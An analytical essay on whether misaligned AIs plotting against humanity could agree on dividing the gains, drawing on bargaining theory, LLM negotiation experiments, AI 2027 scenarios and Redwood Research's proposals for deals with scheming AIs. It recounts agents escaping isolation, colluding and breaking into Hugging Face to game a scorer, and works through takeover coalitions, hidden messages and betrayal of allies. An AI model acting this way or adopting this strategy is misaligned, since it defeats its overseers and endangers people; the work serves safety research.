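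Across the experiments, between 8% and 33% of negotiations ended without a deal. Negotiations failed most often when both people knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. The negotiators could talk to each other, and either fair split would have left each of them better off than no deal.

In a third experiment, people could choose to reveal what they knew about the prizes. When only the person with the $20 prize knew both amounts, that person usually kept quiet. Many of the partners complained that something seemed unfair, but most settled for 50 tickets. Secrecy probably prevented some disputes, because it left only one fair split that both people could calculate. AIs that know a lot about one another might therefore have more to disagree about.

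Roth suggested that the failures came from miscoordination, as in the demand game. Suppose the person with the $5 prize asks for either 80 or 50 tickets, and the other asks for either 50 or 20. If they ask for more than 100 in total, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the first person asks for 80 with probability 0.6 and the second asks for 50 with probability 0.375, so 22.5% of negotiations fail. Crawford reports that Roth's version of this model came close to the observed failure rates, but a later, more comprehensive experiment showed that the model didn't fully explain how those rates varied.

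### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues studied the same problem in small learning agents by training them in pairs and then matching agents from separate training runs. The games included a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game, in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. In two other games, the agents collected coins on a grid.

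One training method required the researchers to choose a welfare function, a formula for judging how good an outcome is for both players together. Some agents learned to maximize the total payoff, while others learned to avoid inequality as well. The researchers scored each pair by the welfare function under which it did best, so that no single idea of fairness determined the results.

In the games with one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, agents paired with a new partner did slightly worse than with the partner they had trained with if both had the same welfare function, and much worse if their welfare functions differed. In the asymmetric coin game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

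The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, did not use an explicit welfare function. In the concert game, separate runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Training on the same game with the same algorithm therefore did not guarantee compatible behavior. In the asymmetric coin game, most runs favored fairly equal outcomes, and the remaining differences between runs caused few additional problems.

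The researchers then gave some agents a list of acceptable welfare functions. If such an agent detected that its partner was following a different one, it picked again at random from its list. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent that would accept either welfare function ended up following the one its partner insisted on.

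If two agents follow different norms and neither is exploitable in this way, each can get at most what the other's norm would give them. Suppose the first concertgoer's policy is part of an equilibrium at Bach, and the second's is part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky. When the two play each other, the first can average at most 2 per round, their payoff at Stravinsky. If they got more, they could also have gained by switching to this policy in the Stravinsky equilibrium, so it wouldn't have been an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second can average at most 1, their payoff at Bach.

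These results show how AIs with conflicting norms can fail, but not how often capable AIs would have them. The researchers chose the welfare functions themselves and discarded some runs in which agents trained to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead. The agents also knew each other's payoffs and had no way to discuss their differences.

### Language models in repeated games

More recent experiments use large language models, which can reason in words about what a partner might do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 144 kinds of two-player games for ten rounds each. Each model played itself and every other model. The researchers scored each player by dividing its payoff by the most it could have received if both players had acted for its benefit.

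GPT-4 had the best overall results. It scored 0.99 in games where both players could get what they wanted, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and 0.80 in the family that includes the concert game.

GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma mostly by defecting, so its score of 0.87 is not evidence of cooperation. If its partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would behave this way, it defected in all ten rounds. It became more forgiving when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

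The experiment also did not test superrationality. The basic prompts contained only the rules and the history of play, so a model playing against itself had no particular reason to think its opponent was a copy.

In the concert game, going to the same event gave 10 points to the player who preferred it and 7 to the other. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, even with a partner that took turns between the two events, so they chose the same event only half the time. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas each would have received 85 if both had taken turns. When the payoffs changed, GPT-4 still didn't take turns but switched to whichever event had become its favorite.

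GPT-4 did predict its partner's moves correctly from the fifth round onward when the researchers asked it to. When they asked it to predict before each choice, it also began taking turns from the fifth round. In a separate experiment with 195 people, those who played the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often than those who played the ordinary version. Better reasoning about a partner can evidently help, at least when there is time to learn what the partner does.

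*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested somewhat newer models in a ten-round concert game. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still largely failed to coordinate. In the first round, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral Large tended to choose opposite options. Similar reasoning could have caused this, as it can for the two concertgoers. AIs dividing the gains from a revolt might not get more rounds in which to coordinate.

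Players can coordinate at a high rate without dividing the payoffs fairly. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, two players who always go to the first player's favorite event coordinate perfectly, but over ten rounds the first player gets 100 points and the second gets 70. If they alternate between their favorite events instead, they coordinate just as well and get 85 each.

All of these models are at least two years old. Current ones are much more capable and might take turns without special prompting. That would be an improvement, but taking turns is an unusually obvious compromise because the two players' payoffs mirror each other.

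### Language models that negotiate

Language models reach many more agreements when they can make explicit offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analyzes 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time despite having private information. They captured 95.4% of the available gains, not counting the cost of delay.

However, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The extra time wasted between 21% and 34% of the available gains, and most of the agents' losses did not show up in the rate of agreement.

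This is good evidence that AIs from different developers can usually make a deal, but it doesn't show that they share a rule for dividing the gains. A model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain more than its capability was. The prompt's instruction about how patient to be had the strongest influence on the division, accounting for 90% of the variance that the analysis could explain. The researchers varied this instruction separately from what the agents actually lost by delaying, so the division depended heavily on how the agents were told to bargain.

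Restricting the agents to sending only numbers shifted the gains in different directions for different companies' models. AIs that relied purely on correlated reasoning couldn't even exchange numbers, so we can infer little about how they would do from the high rate of agreement.

The models may also have reached so many deals because they gave way easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people with agents based on GPT-4o. The two groups gained similar amounts, but people leaned toward fair exchanges, while the AI agents made concessions to get their proposals accepted. The paper warns that agents who concede too readily invite exploitation. If this habit comes from training models to be agreeable assistants, a misaligned AI that cared about its own share might not have it. GPT-4 was stubborn in the concert game, which shows how much such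 habits can vary between models and settings.

There is even less evidence about whether AIs would use safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk has planned tests of current models but reports no results in its research agenda. Its researchers say that, anecdotally, the models have mostly been poor at reasoning about the concept, even with substantial context. They think clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they don't know how much they can learn about future models from current ones.

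### The Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how AI agents worked together without permission in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

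Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents assigned one another work and developed rules for sharing resources. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but could give the others useful information. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

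The incident is strong evidence that AIs can solve a collective action problem without being asked, but weak evidence about how rivals would divide gains, because these agents had very little to divide. They all came from one developer and were working on the same kind of task, and those with impossible tasks shared an objective. If one agent had found a general way to fool the scorer, all of them could have used it without leaving less for anyone else. If the scorer could have passed only 100 agents, they would have had to decide which ones, and the incident would be much better evidence about bargaining.

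The agents had to decide who would take risks for the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left and persuaded them to run the dangerous experiments, sometimes with considerable pressure. One recruiter argued in a message that the other agent had already lost its chance of a valid score. This was a sensible way to assign the risks, but it relied on finding agents with little to lose, so it doesn't show that an agent with good prospects would have given them up.

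METR also found a few trades. In one, two agents each agreed to help maintain a file for the other. They were exchanging the same service, so the terms were obvious. Agents sometimes came into conflict even though they had so much in common and had rules for coordinating.

We also can't tell how much the agents relied on reasoning alike, because they could talk constantly and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The investigators didn't study how training had produced this behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details are uncertain.

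An experiment on the bargaining problem itself would need AIs with different goals and a limited resource they all wanted. Researchers could tell the AIs how similarly they reason and have each one choose a division without communicating. They could then compare how often the AIs' demands were compatible in symmetric situations and in situations where two impartial rules recommended different splits.

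## How would AIs that unite against humans divide the gains?

Misaligned AIs that overthrew humanity would have to divide everything humans now control, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had almost nothing to divide. The best-known arguments that AIs with different goals would unite against humans explain how the AIs would come to trust one another, but include much less about who would get what.

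### The argument for a united bloc

In the 2023 post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis considers a plan in which humans make superintelligent AIs supervise one another and reward them for exposing plots. Ruthenis expects the AIs to conspire anyway, because each can infer that if it decides to conspire and "honestly divide the gains", the others will too. This assumes that AIs reason more alike as they improve. Humans can't reason as the AIs do or predict their decisions, so humans have no part in the deal.

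One commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to think about how to divide the gains, because an AI might briefly work on an intensive-care patient's treatment, lose all memory of it, and then check whether a building is structurally sound. Some software does work like that, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident stayed in contact for hours and kept shared files.

It is uncertain whether capable AIs will come to reason alike. Even if they do, the step about dividing the gains needs more support. Conspiring may give the AIs more to share in total, but an AI that does well under human control could still lose by joining a revolt if its share were small.

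Ruthenis argues that AIs conspiring against humans would be honest with each other. If joining the conspiracy and then cheating the other members were a good plan, all the AIs would adopt it, none could trust the others, and the conspiracy would never form. Each AI therefore gives up the plan to cheat, knowing that the others will too. This gives the AIs a reason to keep to a division once they have one, but it doesn't determine which division they should choose.

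The post compares the AIs to two criminals who have agreed to claim they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, they will separately tell the police the same story about what they ate and argued about. The comparison works because neither criminal cares what they supposedly ate. If the police already know that one of them planned the robbery and the other just drove the car, each would prefer to be the driver. Knowing each other well might then lead them to tell stories that don't match.

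Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a shorter version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals has a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the superintelligences cooperate with one another but not with humans. But many equilibria fit that description. Each AI could take 5% of the universe, or one could take 81% and the others 1% each, with humans getting nothing either way.

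Yudkowsky gives an example in which two AIs agree to an even split. One designs tiny machines for humans and secretly wants to make staples, while the other checks the designs and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits to share half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. This works if the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks human-level intelligences couldn't do.

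The example avoids a dispute by letting the designer propose the terms, as in the ultimatum game. But the designer might not offer half. If the checker values the reward for honest checking as much as a thousandth of the universe, an offer of 1% is ten times better. A checker that expected such an offer could commit to reporting any design that came with less than 99%. Half is a plausible focal point for two otherwise similar AIs, but it is much less clear what division would seem obvious to 20 AIs with different resources and abilities.

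Ruthenis also argues that the alliance doesn't depend on unusual decision theory. Powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate faster and in more detail than the weaker ones can. If the AIs can talk, they could haggle over the division, and language models that exchange offers already reach a deal in most cases. This is probably the most realistic reason to expect an agreed division. However, it conflicts with the claim that the AIs need no discussion, and supervised AIs might have no safe opportunity to haggle until the humans are gone.

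### A successor that serves them all

Superintelligent AIs might be able to specify their own values precisely. Ruthenis suggests they could then create a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs and give it all their resources. They couldn't do this while humans were watching, but knowing that they could do it later might make them willing to revolt. Humans couldn't join the agreement, because people who don't know how to align an AI can't check whether the successor has their values.

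Ruthenis acknowledges that building the successor may be difficult, since each AI might sabotage the work to favor its own values. But humans manage to make international treaties, and he expects superintelligent AIs to do at least as well. Cryptography might let each AI approve the successor only if it has the values the others promised.

If this worked, it would solve the enforcement problem, because the successor would carry out the agreement whether or not the original AIs trusted one another. But the AIs have to choose the weights before they can verify that the successor has them. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason for a compromise to be a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights.

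Weights can also be a poor way to divide the gains because a slight difference between them can give one AI everything, as in the earlier 100-unit example. The AIs could avoid this by having the successor follow fixed shares or draw lots, but then they would have to agree on the shares or the odds.

Wei Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory, has argued in online discussions that merging could make coordination easy for AIs. He thinks they could isolate the parts of their neural networks that encode what they value and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs, so they might not need to write their goals down as formulas. But he thinks they would probably have to look inside those parts to determine the weights, which makes sense because the outputs may have no common scale.

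When another participant asked what would make bargaining itself easier for AIs, Dai said he hadn't thought about it much. He suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could make better use of formal bargaining solutions. He also thought enforcement is usually a greater obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. Large companies, for instance, lose effort to shirking and infighting because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

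Dai may be right about companies, but employees usually know their salaries before they start work. The labor market and the employment contract have already settled much of the division, so it makes sense that most of the remaining trouble is with enforcement. AIs planning a revolt would have no going rate to guide how they divide the gains.

The AIs could instead base the division on what each would get by fighting. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources to divide, and A would win a war for them with probability 0.6. If the war would destroy 20 units, A expects 48 from fighting and B expects 32. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68. They could equally split the 20 units that peace saves, which gives A 58, or they could divide all 100 units in proportion to each AI's chance of winning, which gives A 60.

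These answers are close because the war would destroy little. If it would destroy 80 units, A expects 12 from fighting and B expects 8. Splitting the 80 units saved by avoiding war equally gives A 52 in total, while dividing everything by the odds of winning still gives it 60. Knowing who would win therefore does less to determine the division when war is more destructive, although both AIs then have more reason to avoid it. Dividing by strength would also reward an AI for acquiring weapons before it negotiates.

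### Acting first and dividing later

The AIs might not need to agree on a division in advance. Suppose each has 5 units while humans are in control, and a successful revolt would give them 100 to share. Each could join in the hope of getting more than 5 and argue about the division afterward.

Allies who can't agree on how to divide the gains may still stay together long enough to win, as some human allies have. A critic of Ruthenis's post argued that partially aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around humanity, and that the misaligned ones would form a rival coalition out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The critic thought the Axis powers would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won, just as the West and the Soviet Union soon came into conflict. But the West and the Soviet Union had already defeated Germany by then.

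Postponing the division is more dangerous if victory makes one ally much stronger than the other. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because wars are costly, some settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting under broad conditions. He finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement.

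A commitment problem can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength to demand more later, so its rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the rival attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

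His model has two states, A and B, that divide something of value in every period. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and rises to *p*₂ afterward. War costs B an amount *c*, and δ measures how much each state values the next period compared with the present one. B attacks in the first period if:

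- δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and war costs B one period's total. The left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. B expects 4 from fighting immediately and at most 1.9 from waiting, even if A lets it have everything in the first period.

The same problem could arise between two AIs planning a revolt. Suppose A and B each have 25 units while humans are in control, and would have 100 units in total after a successful revolt. They promise to take 50 each. They are evenly matched during the revolt, but A runs the robot factories and would have a 90% chance of winning a fight against B afterward. The winner would take all 100 units, but each AI would lose 10 units by fighting.

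After the revolt, A expects 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it won't settle for less than 80 unless something binds it to its promise. B expects nothing from fighting and gets at most 20 from a settlement. B's prospects before the revolt are:

| What happens | Units B expects |
|---|---|
| B stays under human control | 25 |
| B revolts and A keeps its promise | 50 |
| B revolts and they settle after A has become stronger | 0 to 20 |
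| B revolts and attacks A while they are evenly matched | 40 |

If A can't bind itself, B does best by joining the revolt and turning on A before the revolt is over, assuming their fight doesn't let the humans recover. Each AI then expects 40, which is less than it would get if A could keep its promise.

Dai made a similar point about replacing a war with a lottery. Suppose country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome instead. But if nobody could enforce the result, A could lose the roll and go to war anyway. Accepting the lottery would then raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason to accept it.

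Ruthenis's argument for honesty is most useful here. If B can predict whether A will keep its promise, and would join only if A will keep it, then A has a reason to be an AI that keeps promises even after it no longer needs B. Code that B can inspect might give B the same assurance. But A can keep a promise of 50 units only if the two have already agreed on 50. If they have only promised to be fair, A may sincerely think that running the factories entitles it to 70.

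A and B could also commit to bargain after the revolt as if they were still evenly matched. This would protect B from A's new strength and give both AIs time to think, but they would still need a bargaining rule.

AIs that can't bind themselves might be able to keep the balance of power from shifting. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Similarly, A could give B half the factories as they captured them.

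This is easier with some assets than with others. When states bargain over territory that is a source of power, Fearon finds that war is possible only if even the smallest feasible transfer would sharply change the odds of victory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in such disputes, in preventive wars, and in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first.

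Computing power resembles strategic territory, since an AI that gets more of it can run more copies of itself and improve its weapons faster. The AIs could divide millions of chips a few at a time, but they might find it much harder to divide the only factory that can make new ones.

### How rival AIs settle their terms in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, has an ending in which an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 agree to support each other's interests against the humans, even though their misaligned goals differ somewhat. The scenario suggests that such AIs could then design a new superintelligence that carries out a compromise or obeys a treaty, and let it replace them both.

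The replacement happens gradually, while each side monitors the other. Suppose each AI starts with 100 units of infrastructure and one defects when the replacement is 30% complete. The defector has 70 units left and faces 130, made up of its rival's 100 and the 30 of its own that already run the new system. It could hide a data center, but the new system would be bound to search for it.

This mechanism is a good answer to Fearon's commitment problem once the replacement is well advanced, but it protects a weaker AI less at the beginning. If one AI has 200 units and the other has 50, the stronger AI still controls more than the weaker AI and the new system combined until the new system has taken over 37.5% of the stronger AI's infrastructure. The mechanism can enforce almost any treaty, but it doesn't determine what the treaty should contain.

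A follow-up scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a different merger. An American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then contacts a Chinese AI called Deep-1. To prevent betrayal, they form a joint entity made up of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. When two American AI companies merge in the same scenario, the shareholders of one receive 40% of the new company, but there is no comparable figure for the AIs' merger.

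Agent-4 then provides insights that make Deep-1 far more capable. Within weeks, Deep-1 nearly matches Agent-4. The Chinese company renames Deep-1 to Deep-2 and freezes its copies of Agent-4. Deep-2 remains an ally in the story, but Agent-4 has given away much of its bargaining power.

According to a comment on the scenario, a later superintelligence called Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and Deep-2 to 50%, and leaves the rest to human institutions. Deep-2 would plausibly get the larger share if the division reflected how strong each AI was when they settled it. But an AI as good at prediction as Agent-4 might have foreseen this and demanded a guaranteed share before it shared its insights.

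## Does an unsettled division make humans safer?

An AI that doubts its allies will give it a decent share could look for a better offer from humans. Suppose humans offer it a share *h* of everything at stake if it stays out of a revolt. Let *p* be the chance that the revolt succeeds, *q* the chance that the AIs then fail to agree on a division, *s* the AI's share if they do agree, and *w* what it has left after a conflict if they don't. If the revolt fails, the AI gets nothing. Joining is better if:

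- *p*[(1 − *q*)*s* + *qw*] > *h*

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.1. Joining is then worth about 0.25 if *q* is 0.2, and about 0.11 if *q* is 0.8. An offer of 0.15 would be too small in the first case and large enough in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

The size of the effect depends on how destructive a conflict would be. If *w* were 0.4, joining would be worth 0.29 when *q* is 0.2 and still 0.25 when *q* is 0.8. Safe Pareto improvements raise *w*, so they could make AIs harder to persuade with an offer not to join, while making wars between AIs less destructive.

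Disagreement also does little for humans if *h* is zero. In the first example, joining is worth 0.06 even to an AI that is certain of a conflict. "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one," says a person quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article that describes bargaining with AI as still far outside mainstream debate. (*h* can also be whatever the AI already gets under human control.)

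### Why not side with humans?

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin accepted most of the *AI 2027* scenario for the sake of argument but doubted its ending, because he thought humans could defend themselves against the AIs' weapons. In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden worried that if all the superintelligent AIs were misaligned, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would collude with each other instead of with a group of humans. Humans can make offers openly, and a single AI that accepted one could expose all the others.

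If Davidson is right, *p* depends on what the other AIs choose. Suppose ten AIs plan a revolt that will fail if any of them reports it. If each independently has a 10% chance of accepting a human offer, there is only about a 35% chance that none accepts.

AIs that reason alike don't choose independently. Suppose humans promise a share of 0.2 to whichever of the ten AIs is first to report the planned revolt. If nobody reports it, the revolt has a 60% chance of success, after which each AI would get 0.1. An AI that expects the others to stay silent whatever it does can expect 0.2 from reporting and 0.06 from staying silent, so it reports. An AI that is certain the others will do as it does expects all ten to report if it reports, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of being first. Reporting is then worth 0.02, less than the 0.06 from staying silent, so it stays silent.

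This assumes that the ten AIs expect to agree on a division. Suppose a conflict would leave each of them with 0.01. If they think the chance of a conflict is above about 74%, the revolt is worth less than 0.02 to each of them, and all ten hurry to report it. In this example, decision correlation protects the conspiracy from informers unless the bargaining problem is bad enough.

Another commenter, GideonF, suggested a much bigger deal, in which one misaligned AI could use humanity's resources to defeat two others and receive 80% of the future in return. Joining the other AIs instead would give it about a third. Ruthenis replied that humans can't enforce such a deal or verify that the AI will keep it, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. If humans asked for tools to check the AI's intentions, it would give them ones that didn't work.

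Ruthenis's objection is strong against any deal that leaves one AI more powerful than everybody else, but weaker against buying information, because an AI that has exposed a plot can't take the information back. Still, Finnveden thinks humans may eventually be unable to tell which AIs are misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. If two factions accused each other, humans might not know which to believe. Davidson thought some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers.

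### Can other AIs outbid humans?

A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expected partly aligned AIs to side with humans. The commenter also thought misaligned AIs are almost by definition selfish and power-seeking, and so opposed to one another. Ruthenis conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one he had set out to refute.

His own post describes a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often. Each finds out what the tribe has offered and uses it to bargain with the other. Eventually one power makes the other a better offer than the tribe could, and they exploit the tribe together. The commenter objected that colonial powers mostly competed, and that a tribe's choice of ally could matter a great deal. The Cherokee,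 for instance, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often colonized people ended up better off, and the commenter replied that outcomes varied, without claiming they were generally good.

To put numbers on Ruthenis's story, suppose A and B plan a revolt that has a 60% chance of success and would yield gains worth 1. They expect to split the gains equally, so each expects 0.3. Humans offer A 0.35 to stay out. If B hears about this, it can promise A 60% of the gains, which is worth 0.36 to A and leaves B with 0.24. The human offer has then raised A's share of the gains without preventing the revolt. If humans offer B nothing, they might have to offer A nearly 0.6 before B would stop bidding.

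B can outbid the humans only if it knows about their offer and can renegotiate with A. If A and B have never communicated, and each has inferred that they would split the gains equally, A takes the 0.35. Ruthenis's argument is therefore much more convincing for AIs that can talk freely than for AIs that rely on correlated reasoning. He expects superintelligent AIs to find ways to talk, perhaps by hiding messages in ordinary text where humans can't detect them. Finnveden also thinks they will probably manage to communicate.

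The commenter's hope also requires that some powerful AIs are at least partly aligned. In the exchange about Buterin's essay, Abram Demski pointed out that AI companies use similar methods and data, so having many companies might not produce AIs with very different loyalties. Kokotajlo expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, and feared that AIs six months behind the leaders would lose. Davidson thought a six-month delay might not matter much, since any AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

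### Would an AI believe the offer?

If an AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will honor an offer of 0.3, the offer is worth 0.15 to it. In the opening example, that is better than joining when *q* is 0.8 but not when *q* is 0.2. Humans could compensate by offering more. However, *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal by the AI safety organization Redwood Research for trading with misaligned AIs, warns that AIs may not believe an offer that is too large.

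AIs have good reasons to be suspicious of human offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes them as in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because humans have so much control over them. Developers already train AIs on invented facts, and an offer could be invented too. Admitting to being misaligned is also risky for an AI, because it will normally forget the negotiation while the humans remember what it told them.

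The law doesn't help much either, because an AI is not a legal person and can't sue over a broken contract. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the AIs' interests. Developers would pay the foundation, which would hold most of the money until humans could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. For this to work, the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company that trained it.

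The people making the offer may also not own what they are offering. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people alive today can't reliably commit the resources of the far future, and that future generations can't take part in the negotiations. It therefore favors deals that both sides can complete soon. One reader added that governments would strongly disapprove of companies negotiating with AIs they knew to be misaligned. The post treats the barriers as roughly multiplying together, so a generous offer can make up for low credibility but not for a complete lack of it.

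Davidson nevertheless thinks humans may be better than AIs at making credible promises. Humans have legal institutions that they want to preserve. AIs planning a revolt are breaking the law and lying, which gives their allies less reason to trust them. He compares the AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the AIs would try to make sure each still had bargaining power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises.

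Finnveden mainly doubts that humans would make the offers at all. Even if credible offers of a large share of the future would prevent a takeover, he puts the chance that humans would make them below 50%. Davidson answered that only a few people need to agree to a payment, and that the payment can be small if each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last.

A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* makes the same point about AIs with limited wants, which would cost only a tiny fraction of all future resources to buy off. Suppose an AI wants just enough computing power to run one program forever. It would be satisfied with either an agreed share or what remains after a conflict, so joining the revolt gives it a 60% chance of getting what it wants, whatever *q* is. It should accept the human offer if it is more than 60% confident that humans will pay. An unsettled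 division makes no difference to this AI and matters most to AIs that always want more, which are also the most expensive to pay.

### Paying an AI before its successors exist

Humans are in the strongest position when they negotiate with an AI that is too weak to take over. Redwood Research imagines a model called CoCo-Q that secretly sabotages safety research in March 2028. It has no realistic chance of seizing power, but its sabotage helps a later misaligned model, CoCo-R, seize it. CoCo-Q could instead make a deal with humans, offering to demonstrate that it is misaligned, reveal security holes, or explain the signals its copies use to collude.

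CoCo-Q has to choose between humans, who can negotiate with it now, and CoCo-R, an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose CoCo-Q thinks that CoCo-R has a 40% chance of taking over with its help, and that there is a 10% chance that CoCo-R would then reward it with a share of 0.05. Helping CoCo-R is then worth 0.002. If humans offer CoCo-Q 0.01 and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the offer is genuine, the offer is worth 0.005, so CoCo-Q should accept it.

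The bargaining problem helps humans here, because CoCo-Q can't discuss terms with CoCo-R and can only guess what CoCo-R will consider a fair reward. But the advantage disappears if the two models have the same goals, since they have nothing to divide. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by changing major elements of training, such as the data, from one model to the next.

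Waiting may also make a deal harder. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) observes that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. If humans and an AI each think they might lose, both may gain from a promise that the winner will share. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to promise anything.

The opportunity to trade could be brief. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes progress so fast that one model is easy to control without paying it, while the next is too powerful and ambitious to accept anything its developer can credibly offer, such as $100 billion. The post also notes that humans may not want to help an early AI if its values are much worse than those of its likely successors.

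### Smaller blocs

If the misaligned AIs can't all agree on a division, some of them still might. A smaller group has fewer members to satisfy and can give each a larger share, so it could be worth joining even if it is less likely to win.

Suppose five AIs consider a revolt, and any two of them have a 90% chance of accepting the same division, independently of the other pairs. Five AIs form ten pairs, so there is only about a 35% chance that all of them agree. If they do, each gets 0.2. If the members of a bloc don't agree, they fight until only a tenth of the total is left and share that equally. The table compares a bloc of all five with a bloc of two:

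| | Five AIs | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the revolt succeeds | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that they agree on a division | 35% | 90% |
| Share for each if they agree | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share for each after a conflict | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Value of joining | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The smaller bloc is half as likely to succeed, but joining it is worth nearly three times as much. An offer of 0.1 would keep an AI out of the larger bloc but not the smaller one. The unsettled division has halved the risk of a successful revolt.

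The three AIs left out of the smaller bloc might help humans, as an AI outside a stable coalition would have reason to. Whether they could help enough depends on their strength. Kokotajlo thinks the world might cope with misalignment in its weaker AIs but not in its most powerful ones. The strongest bloc might even be millions of copies of a single model, which can revolt without bargaining if they share a goal.

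AIs might also do great damage without forming a bloc. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests that poorly coordinated AIs could still fight a guerrilla war that disrupts human government. They would need to agree on very little, since each could attack for its own reasons.

### What happens to humans if the AIs fight?

In the inequality, *q* is the chance that the AIs fail to agree after a successful revolt. By then humans have already lost control, so the failure doesn't help them. Humans benefit only if the AIs foresee the failure and decide not to revolt.

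The AIs might underestimate the chance that they will disagree about how to divide the gains. Suppose the real chance is 0.8, but each AI believes it is 0.2 because it is confident that the others will accept its idea of a fair split. In the opening example, each AI would turn down a human offer of 0.15 because it thinks joining the revolt is worth 0.25. If the revolt succeeds, the AIs will probably fight each other. Both the humans and the AIs would have been better off if the AIs had been less confident.

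A war between AIs could kill humans even without a revolt. Torges compares the danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a nuclear war even though both regarded it as a moral catastrophe. He thinks that in the worst cases, a bargaining failure could cause human extinction or something worse. This could happen even if the AIs served their developers faithfully.

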